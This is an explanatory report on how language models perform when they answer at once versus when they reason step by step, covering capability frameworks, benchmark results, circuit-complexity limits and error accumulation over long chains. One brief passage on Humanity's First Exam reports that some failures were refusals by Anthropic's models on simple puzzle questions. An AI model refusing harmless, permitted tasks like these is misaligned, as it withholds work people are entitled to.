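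Captions probably give a model more practice at naming objects than at counting or locating them. Someone who captions a photo of a key ring will mention the keys, but seldom how many there are or which one is on top. A model's quick visual judgement is therefore probably good at naming things and worse at number and position.

People also have uneven abilities. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule among professionals. Auditors may be good with hard data, such as the money customers owe a firm, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

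### Ways of counting domains

Whether fast answers cover "most domains" depends on what counts as a domain. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts abilities instead of subjects. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results.

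| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

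GPT-4 came out before reasoning models, and more than half of its points are for knowledge, reading and writing, where recognition helps a lot. GPT-5 scored only one point more than GPT-4 for knowledge, but six more for mathematics and seven more for reasoning about new problems. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories, which has little to do with fast or slow thinking, since a model's network normally stays fixed after training. Weighting the domains equally is a choice, and an employer who wanted a legal researcher would weight them differently. Both models are also old by now, so the scores in each domain are more useful than the totals.

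*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework, which also has ten parts but adds attention, social cognition and metacognition. Its main advantage is that it compares systems with people. Evaluators would give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a system and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. They would then report what percentage of those people the system beat on each part. Encyclopaedic knowledge would therefore not offset below-average perception, and Burnell and colleagues expect a system with that profile to struggle with some tasks that most people can do. Their published profiles are of hypothetical systems. They leave speed out of the ten parts because it depends partly on hardware, but they still want evaluators to measure it.

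Neither scheme separates fast answers from slow ones. A third comes closer because it rates the questions as well as the systems. This scheme, from *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), has 18 scales, each rating how much a question demands of one ability or area of knowledge, from 0 to "5 or more". In one well-known test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. According to the 2025 preprint of the same work, this question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

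Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the level that each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks demands on several scales, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate success at a given level on one scale, they used only questions that demanded no more than that level on any other scale, so that a failure would be evidence about the ability being measured. The ratings help explain why one small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one set of maths problems and 13.3% on another, though the creators of each set described it as a test of mathematical reasoning.

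The researchers tested 15 models, none newer than early 2025, on text-only questions. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did markedly better on quantitative and logical reasoning, on picking out relevant information and, less predictably, on understanding other minds. This suggests that a large model has most of its breadth of knowledge before it writes any reasoning, while the other abilities depend more on the written reasoning.

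### Choosing by probability alone

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually clean test of fast answers, though the models it tested are now old. The test, BrainBench, uses the summaries of 200 articles that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Each summary has an altered version that keeps the background and methods but changes the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task was to tell the real summary from the altered one.

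The models didn't write a word. For each summary x₁, x₂, …, xₜ, the experimenters calculated the perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)).

A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. The summary with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, so the model could not write down a consideration and return to it.

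The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human score to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters, small even then, did about as well as larger ones. Each model was more accurate when the gap in perplexity was larger, so the gap worked as a measure of confidence.

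Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the articles, using a standard check that did detect memorisation of the Gettysburg Address. Models also did no better on articles from early in 2023 than on later ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the experimenters showed only the sentences that contained the changed result. If clumsy wording in those sentences had given the edits away, accuracy should have stayed high. An edit might still have clashed subtly with the rest of the summary, although the editors tried to keep everything consistent.

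Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain the gap. Neuroscientists usually read a result without first committing to a guess, so they get little practice at prediction with feedback. The models got that practice in training, where they predicted the next words of papers, including the results. BrainBench is still easier than predicting an experiment's result in advance, because it narrows the possibilities to two.

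Luo and colleagues suspected that a chain of thought would not help here, because the prediction combines many weak signals from different parts of the field. They thought subjects built on logical deduction, such as mathematics, might be less suited to this approach. Fast answers are indeed less successful in mathematics. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once. Placing meaningless text such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised this to 51%, presumably because the extra tokens allowed the network to do more computation. For Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, experimenters blocked reasoning in 14 models on 43 benchmarks, which covered coding, factual knowledge and the use of software tools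 as well as mathematics.

### What people see in a glimpse

Fast answers about images can be compared with those of people who get only a glimpse. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 questions about pictures from ten existing benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. People saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for an eye movement, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after seeing the picture or both before and after.

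| Viewing condition | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds, question afterwards | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds, question known in advance | 68.7% |
| No time limit, question afterwards | 75.8% |
| No time limit, question known in advance | 81.0% |

Of 20 models, 13 beat people who glimpsed the pictures, and six beat people who knew the question and had no time limit. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%. When Kang and colleagues withheld the pictures, the models scored between 49% and 60%, so most of the better models' success came from the pictures, not clues in the questions.

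People could look at each picture for only 80 milliseconds, but they could think about it afterwards for as long as they liked. On questions about tiny details in large images, they barely beat chance even without the time limit, because they couldn't zoom in. An earlier study that tested people under more favourable conditions had put human accuracy on that benchmark at almost 99%. The results are therefore good evidence that current models take in more from a picture than a person does in a glimpse, but weaker evidence that models beat a person who can look properly.

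Six of the models summarize the picture before combining it with the question, so their answers are the closest in the study to pure first impressions. They scored between 57% and 64%, lower than people who only glimpsed the picture. The other 14 models process the picture and the question together. The stronger of these tended to get the same items wrong as people who had unlimited time to look, even after Kang and colleagues adjusted for differences in accuracy.

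Other tests also show that machine vision is uneven. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a model can combine small cues into a whole figure. On 60 items given to both models and people, three models scored between 18% and 30%, while two people averaged 67%. But on one family of puzzles in the wider test, the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%.

Counting needs particular care in such comparisons. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) points out that people who see a picture only briefly also lose the ability to count exactly. A model that can't count 14 mugs at once is failing at a task that people do by looking from one mug to the next.

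### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how often the best models fail at things that people find easy. The team, all from Google, sorted embarrassing failures that people had posted on social media into narrow abilities, such as counting objects or reversing a string of letters, and then wrote new questions. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

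A question qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 failed it at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd. The team then wrote variants of each question that changed names, layout or details but kept the logic. At least one model also had to fail each variant.

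Four people answered each original question, working alone with pen and paper and no calculator. Their answers were right 80.3% of the time, and the median question took them 1.5 minutes. Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three of the four had solved, then removed those with ambiguous wording or other faults. This left 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original and three variants. On the remaining originals, people were right 90.8% of the time, and the median time for the visual and spatial ones was one minute. In Ngo's terms, then, most of these are one-minute rather than one-second tasks.

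Each of 18 models tried every prompt six times, without tools. The main score is the estimated chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. This standard is strict, since a single wrong answer cuts an otherwise perfect family score to one third. If a model gets a prompt right in five of six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15.

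By this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, although they were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last of the 18 with 18.6%, although it was right on 68.7% of single tries. Wrong answers made up 95% of all failures. A few others were refusals, all by Anthropic's models. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about four points.

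GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, like rolls of a die, its chance of sixteen successes in a row would have been

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70.

The measured figure of 92.4% is so much higher because the model's failures cluster on a few prompts. If it always failed the same 2.2% of prompts (12 of the 544), never failed the others, and each of those 12 belonged to a different family, it would answer 124 of the 136 families perfectly, or 91.2%, which is close to the measured figure. Letting the model try four times and counting any success raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so retrying rarely helps. Weaker models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

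### More thinking helps with words more than pictures

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with less thinking effort. The table gives the sixteen-in-a-row score for four of the models in each of the test's broad categories.

| Model and effort | Average thinking tokens | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 204 | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
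| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 14 | 57.2% | 88.9% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 6,616 | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 29 | 55.1% | 63.1% | 67.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 1,838 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 71.6% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, low | 0 | 47.8% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, high | 3,473 | 69.6% | 48.5% | 34.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, minimal | 0 | 2.2% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 14.9% |

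Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low reduced its maths and algorithms score from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Someone asking a single question would notice a smaller decline than the maths and algorithms scores suggest. Across all categories, the model's accuracy on single tries fell only from 95.6% to 90.9%.

The larger models seem to lose consistency more than ability when they think less. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of prompts right at least once in four tries, the same as at its highest setting, but its chance of getting all four right was 90.7%, down from 97.5% at the highest setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, also lost ability. It solved 71% of prompts at least once in four tries without thinking, compared with 91% at high effort.

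The results for Gemini 4 Argon at low effort come closest to a test of a leading model's fast answers. The model got 88.7% of single tries right with no reported thinking tokens, on prompts written to make models fail. Some of its visible replies may have included working, so they may not all be fast answers in the strict sense. This is a strong result for Ng's rule, since people need about a minute for many of the prompts. But Ngo's measure requires a model to beat experts, which an exam in elementary skills can't test.

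Averaged over the 18 models, more effort added 29.7 points on logical deduction and 28.5 on following awkward restrictions, such as a ban on what the model would naturally write. It added 2.0 on reading arrows and pointers and 1.9 on counting objects. A chain of thought supplies the consecutive steps that counting takes. Since those extra steps hardly help, the errors probably begin earlier, when the network has to pick out the separate objects. If a model has merged two overlapping keys into one, its count will be one short even if it lists the keys carefully.

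The errors fit this explanation. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases. Errors of visual perception made up 73%. Images accompany 58% of the prompts, which explains only part of that share. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounts (23%), and models seldom learn either skill from captions. More than half of the miscounts were near misses. In another 8% of wrong answers, models gave the stock answer to a familiar question whose details had changed.

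Vision scores have improved far more with new model versions than with extra thinking. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% in the vision category and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. Visual perception therefore looks like a gap in these models' intuition that developers are closing by changing the models themselves, much as they earlier extended what models know.

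### Why the exam is not a contest

People and the models found different domains difficult. People did worst on maths and algorithms (76%) and best on vision (84%). The models had the opposite order, from 98% on maths and algorithms down to 83% on vision. The human scores cover all the candidate questions, while the models' scores cover only those left after the team removed the ones that people had failed. Many human errors were slips. For example, when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left one out or added one.

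The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than models at simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept questions that some model had failed and most people had solved, and didn't collect questions that people fail and models find easy. This filter alone raised the human score from about 80% to 91%. People also answered only the original questions, once each, so they have no score for sixteen correct answers in a row. If their errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would give them about a 21% chance of doing this. The real figure would probably be higher, because some questions are harder than others for people too.

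The selection is also harder on some models than on others. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the filter selected for weaknesses in earlier models, which the newer ones may only partly share. Twelve of the 18 scored above 90.8% on a single try, even on these questions.

Whether Gemini 3.8 Flash outscores people depends on the choice of questions. It scored 93.5% on HumanVQA, where people with unlimited time scored 81.0%, and 87.1% on Humanity's First Exam, where people scored 90.8% on the surviving originals. To find out whether fast answers beat people in most domains, experimenters would have to choose tasks without regard to who fails them, switch off the model's thinking, and give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults like the one Burnell and colleagues propose. Ngo's stricter version would also require experts in each field, each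 with one second to answer.

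## Problems that need many steps in sequence

Some problems can't be solved by fast judgement, even though each step is trivial. If a ball is hidden under a cup and two cups are swapped once, anyone can say where the ball ends up. With a list of forty swaps, the only way to find out is to work through the list. A language model's wide knowledge doesn't help with such problems, so they are a good test of whether it can work something out. They are also simple enough for mathematicians to prove what a network with a given number of layers can and can't do.

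### Five objects and a list of swaps

Five objects, A to E, start in places 1 to 5, and someone follows a list of instructions that each swap the contents of two places.

| Instruction | Places 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Swap 1 and 5 | A E B D C |
| Swap 3 and 4 | A E D B C |

The third instruction moves E only because the second put E in place 3. If the first instruction had been to swap 1 and 2, the other four instructions would have produced C E D A B, with three of the five objects in different places.

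A person who writes down each row needs only the previous row and one instruction to write the next. A model with a chain of thought can work the same way. A model that answers at once has to get from the list to the last row within its layers. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer can draw on what the layer below computed for all the tokens so far. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that information therefore moves forward at most one step per layer, however long the list is.

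An 80-layer model isn't necessarily limited to 80 swaps, because swaps can be combined in parallel. The first two swaps together amount to a single rearrangement of the five objects, and so do the next two. A network could combine all the neighbouring pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 swaps take only ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed, and a network has to learn this method before it can use it.

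Small networks don't seem to learn sequential problems well unless they write out the steps. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to combine lists of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, even networks with few layers did well.

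The networks that wrote steps were also given more information in training: all the intermediate results. To test whether this explained their success, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results, but didn't feed those predictions back to them as input before they answered. On this task the extra information wasn't enough, and the networks also needed their own earlier results as input.

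He and colleagues ran similar tests with lists of 8 to 128 items, mostly using four-layer networks. Networks that wrote one intermediate result per item solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased those results. Networks trained without written steps solved short lists but failed on longer ones. Adding layers let them handle longer lists before failing, as one would expect if depth was the limit.

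### What one pass can compute

Computer scientists describe these limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if at least half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems these circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

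A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, according to results summarised in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). These results assume that the network stores each number with about log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input. That is just enough to record a position in the input, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, finds that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought put them in TC⁰.

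Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much written steps add.

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 arrangements of five objects |
| Up to a power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

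The problems in the last row form the class that computer scientists call P, which contains most of the problems they regard as practically solvable. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so ten written steps add little to what a model can solve, while a thousand add a lot. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

Li and colleagues' proof shows why such a short chain adds so little. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 chains. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, without extra depth. A thousand such tokens could form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, far too many to try.

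The proof that long chains help is also simple. For any circuit with T gates, the model writes T tokens, one for the output of each gate. To write the next token, it looks up the two earlier values that feed into the next gate and combines them. Each lookup takes only a few layers, and because the result returns to the input as a token, the model can use all its layers again for the following step.

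These theorems show that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. The result about P also assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a layer reads) and a small change to how layers rescale their numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running so many passes of a large model is probably impractical. A calculation that takes n³ steps on an input of n tokens would need a billion passes for an input of 1,000 tokens.

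Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested the predictions of seven theories, including the one based on TC⁰, on trained networks. Predictions that a task would be hard for a single pass were usually right, but predictions that a task would be easy were right much less often. One task was to say whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. This problem is in TC⁰, so a single pass could solve it in principle, but small transformers failed even on the examples they were trained on. A task's membership in TC⁰ therefore means only that nobody has ruled out solving it in a single pass.

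### The unproved assumption

The proof that one pass can't track five objects depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes of problems. Most theorists believe they are, but nobody had proved it when Li and colleagues wrote. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does in the pairing shortcut. David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if a circuit of fixed depth could do it for lists of every length, the two classes would be the same. The same problem with four objects is in TC⁰.

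Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ appears to have remained an open question in autumn 2026, although AI systems settled many old questions in the field. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post from 25 November, Aaronson (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and that OpenAI had found exactly how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices must grow. Neither result compares TC⁰ with NC¹. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions the question. Altabaa and colleagues still treated TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a conjecture in October.

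*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (November 2026) comes closer to the subject. It proves, without unproved assumptions, that some problems in a class called NE need circuits of almost the largest size possible. But NE is much larger than NC¹, since it includes problems whose solutions take exponential time even to check, and the result doesn't show that any problem in NC¹ is hard. The conjecture therefore seems to have still been open in early December 2026.

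The case for written steps would hold even under a weaker assumption, that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Li and colleagues also avoid relying on any unproven conjecture by assuming that the network stores each number with a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. This is arguably more realistic, since developers usually use 16 or 32 bits. One pass can then solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. A transformer with the same fixed precision can if it writes about n steps, so in this setting written steps provably help.

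However, the limits apply to lists of unlimited length. With the pairing shortcut, 80 rounds would cover 2⁸⁰ swaps, more than any real list will contain. So the theorems don't explain why a particular large model fails on a list of 40 swaps. That depends on how well the model uses its layers, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Other ways to add computation

Adding meaningless tokens before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition problems, as mentioned in the previous part. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) reports tests of added spaces, full stops or dashes on models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and larger models generally gained less. Beyond about 1,000 added tokens, accuracy fell to 20–30% in almost all cases,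 about the same as guessing.

Filler gives the network more places to compute in parallel but no more steps in sequence, because the filler's content doesn't depend on anything the network computes. He and colleagues prove that replacing a chain of thought with filler limits a model to what a shallow circuit can compute. Jang and colleagues' results are compatible with this if a single pass could in principle answer the questions they used, but the small model handled those questions badly.

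Sampling many short answers and taking a vote has a similar weakness. *Let Me Think!* (2025) illustrates this with the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. If the connecting route is long, an attempt that follows only a few links will rarely find it, so most of the votes will be guesses. On problems like this, matching one long chain of reasoning can take exponentially many short ones.

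Developers can also add sequential steps without having the model write them out, by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. According to results cited in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such looped models can do any computation that a chain of thought can do without random choices, with as many repetitions as the chain has steps. They also don't have to reduce each intermediate result to a single token.

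The leading models don't seem to have become much deeper, where depth is the number of operations that must run one after another in a single pass from input to output. IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) reported in Chinese that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026 that the company's most advanced models, including Astra, were less than twice as deep as GPT-4. If he is right, depth grew far less in the three and a half years after GPT-4's release than the chain of thought, which went from nothing to thousands of tokens in reasoning models.

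### Combining remembered facts

Questions that require two remembered facts test the same limit with ordinary knowledge. One example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the number of keys on a standard piano?" To answer it, a person has to remember that a piano has 88 keys and then that element 88 is radium. A model that answers at once has to find the number in its earlier layers and look up the element in its later ones.

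Such tests are easy to design badly. A model asked for the capital of the country where the composer of *Finlandia* was born could answer Helsinki from the title alone, without identifying the composer. A correct answer is also weak evidence of multi-step reasoning if the two facts appear together in the training data.

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 models on questions that require combining two facts. Even when the models could give both facts separately, they failed to combine them about 40% of the time. Larger models got more of the individual facts right, but this failure rate was no lower. It fell when the models wrote out the intermediate questions and answers.

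One reason may be that a model sometimes finds the first fact too late. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) took the network's internal state from a later layer, put it back in at an earlier layer and let the computation continue. In up to 66% of the cases that a model had got wrong, at least one such transplant led to the right answer. This suggests that the model often had the information it needed but too few layers left to use it. The method isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenters had to search for the right pair of layers.

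In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts to rule out shortcuts. Models that had learned two facts from separate documents did no better than chance at combining them in a fast answer, but could combine them with a chain of thought. In later work, the same group found that models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Facts that appear many times in different contexts during training may be easier for a model to use in the middle of a forward pass.

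Newer models do better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent reasoning on natural facts* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models on questions much like the piano one. Without written steps, GPT-4 correctly answered about 10% of the two-fact questions and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got about 34% of the three-fact questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-fact questions.

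Four lookups are very few for a network with dozens of layers. Evidently, either each lookup takes many layers or the network can't store its facts in every layer where it might need them. A person would find the four-fact question tedious but not hard, because they could say each answer to themselves before going on, as models do with a chain of thought.

### Accuracy over a long chain

Writing out the steps removes the limit on depth, but it creates many more chances to make a mistake. The formula pⁿ from the earlier discussion of tests, where p is the accuracy per step, treats errors as independent. It gives a model an even chance of success when the number of steps is

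n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with even odds of no error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible length of a task ten times greater. This is one reason why models that score almost equally on short questions can perform very differently on long ones.

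The formula assumes that nobody catches a mistake. Suppose that a checker notices a share c of the wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and has the model redo whatever it rejects. Each step then ends up right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the chance that a step ends up correct is about 0.999, and the length of a chain with even odds of success rises from 69 steps to 687. Adding a checker that catches nine errors in ten therefore helps about as much as cutting the model's error rate to a tenth. A model can also repair a mistake much later, for example when a total doesn't match, so the final answer can be right even if some steps were wrong.

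Formal proof is the extreme case, because a program such as Lean checks every step and accepts no gaps. Aaronson notes that the AI companies have repeatedly backed up their mathematical results with Lean certificates. A model can make thousands of mistakes while searching for such a proof without any of them getting into the finished version. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore show that AI systems can produce very long chains of dependent steps, but they don't imply that a model gets close to 100% of its steps right.

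The assumption of independence is also wrong for reasons unrelated to checking. Suppose a model knows a reliable method for half of its problems and gets 99.9% of the steps right on those, but improvises on the other half and gets only 90% right. Its average accuracy per step is 94.95%, so the formula predicts that it will solve 0.6% of 100-step problems. It would actually solve about 45%, because it solves about 90% of the problems for which it knows the method and almost none of the others. GPT-6.2 Astra's clustered errors on Humanity's First Exam had a similar effect.

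Mistakes can also cause further mistakes, because a model predicts how a text continues, and a text with several errors may well continue with another. This makes long tasks harder than the formula implies.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long procedures uses a children's puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, but may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the nine on top of it. Moving the nine takes the same method with eight, and so on. The rule is short, but the shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

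Researchers at Apple used this and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They chose puzzles because they could change the size of a problem without changing its logic, and because a simulator could check every move. They compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, such as DeepSeek's R1 with DeepSeek's V3.

On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did clearly better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. The Apple team concluded that reasoning models delay this collapse but eventually run into the same fundamental limitations. Two other findings seemed to support this conclusion. Beyond a certain size, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had tokens left. Models given the solution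 procedure in the prompt also failed at about the same size.

A steady error rate would also look like a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves grows so fast.

| Disks | Moves | No errors at 99% per move | No errors at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0% | 2% |

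A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve most five-disk puzzles but hardly any nine-disk ones, with no change in its ability. The sudden drop is therefore weak evidence of a fundamental limit, although it shows that the models weren't catching their errors.

The most widely read reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude Opus, an AI model he credited with most of the writing. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke that got out of hand. Critics found mistakes in its calculations, but its main objections still deserve an answer.

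One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. The Apple team allowed 64,000, and a model had to list every move. If a move takes about ten tokens, 13 disks need about 82,000, so a model would fail however well it understood the puzzle. But ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, and some models had already failed by that size. The limit explains the zero scores on the largest puzzles but not where the collapse began. It may also explain why models wrote less as the puzzles grew, since some stopped after writing that the list would be too long.

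Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple team had wrongly scored the models as failing these puzzles.

The comment also criticised the scoring, because a model that wrote a short program to print all the moves would have scored zero despite showing that it knew the method. Several models could write such a program for 15 disks. But the Apple team meant to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves, which a program doesn't show.

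The last objection was that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, and the Apple results support it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31 moves but failed river crossings that take 11. Most Hanoi moves follow mechanically from the rule, whereas a river crossing may require searching among moves that all look reasonable. The model had probably also seen many more Hanoi solutions in training.

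*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the experiments. Models worked through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that output limits no longer mattered, but they still began to fail at around eight disks. When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs. With a large enough boat, a simple repeating pattern will get any number of pairs across, so this result is less surprising than it sounds.

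The follow-up therefore supports both sides in part. Apple's river-crossing result was largely an artefact, while the Hanoi failures at moderate sizes were real.

### A thousand steps and a million

The Hanoi experiments left it unclear whether models lost track of the procedure or made occasional slips that ruined the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task to separate these possibilities. The model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each round it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan, so any failure had to be one of execution.

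Larger models kept the total correct for many more rounds than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were perfect on the first round. But accuracy per round also fell as the task went on. To test whether this was simply because the text was getting longer, the experimenters rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With the length held constant, models made more errors when the history contained more wrong totals. Making the models larger didn't solve this problem.

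Reasoning models' accuracy hardly depended on the errors in the history, probably because they worked out each round afresh. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, while most of the other models managed a few hundred or fewer. If errors were independent, a model would need an accuracy of about 99.93% per step to have a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

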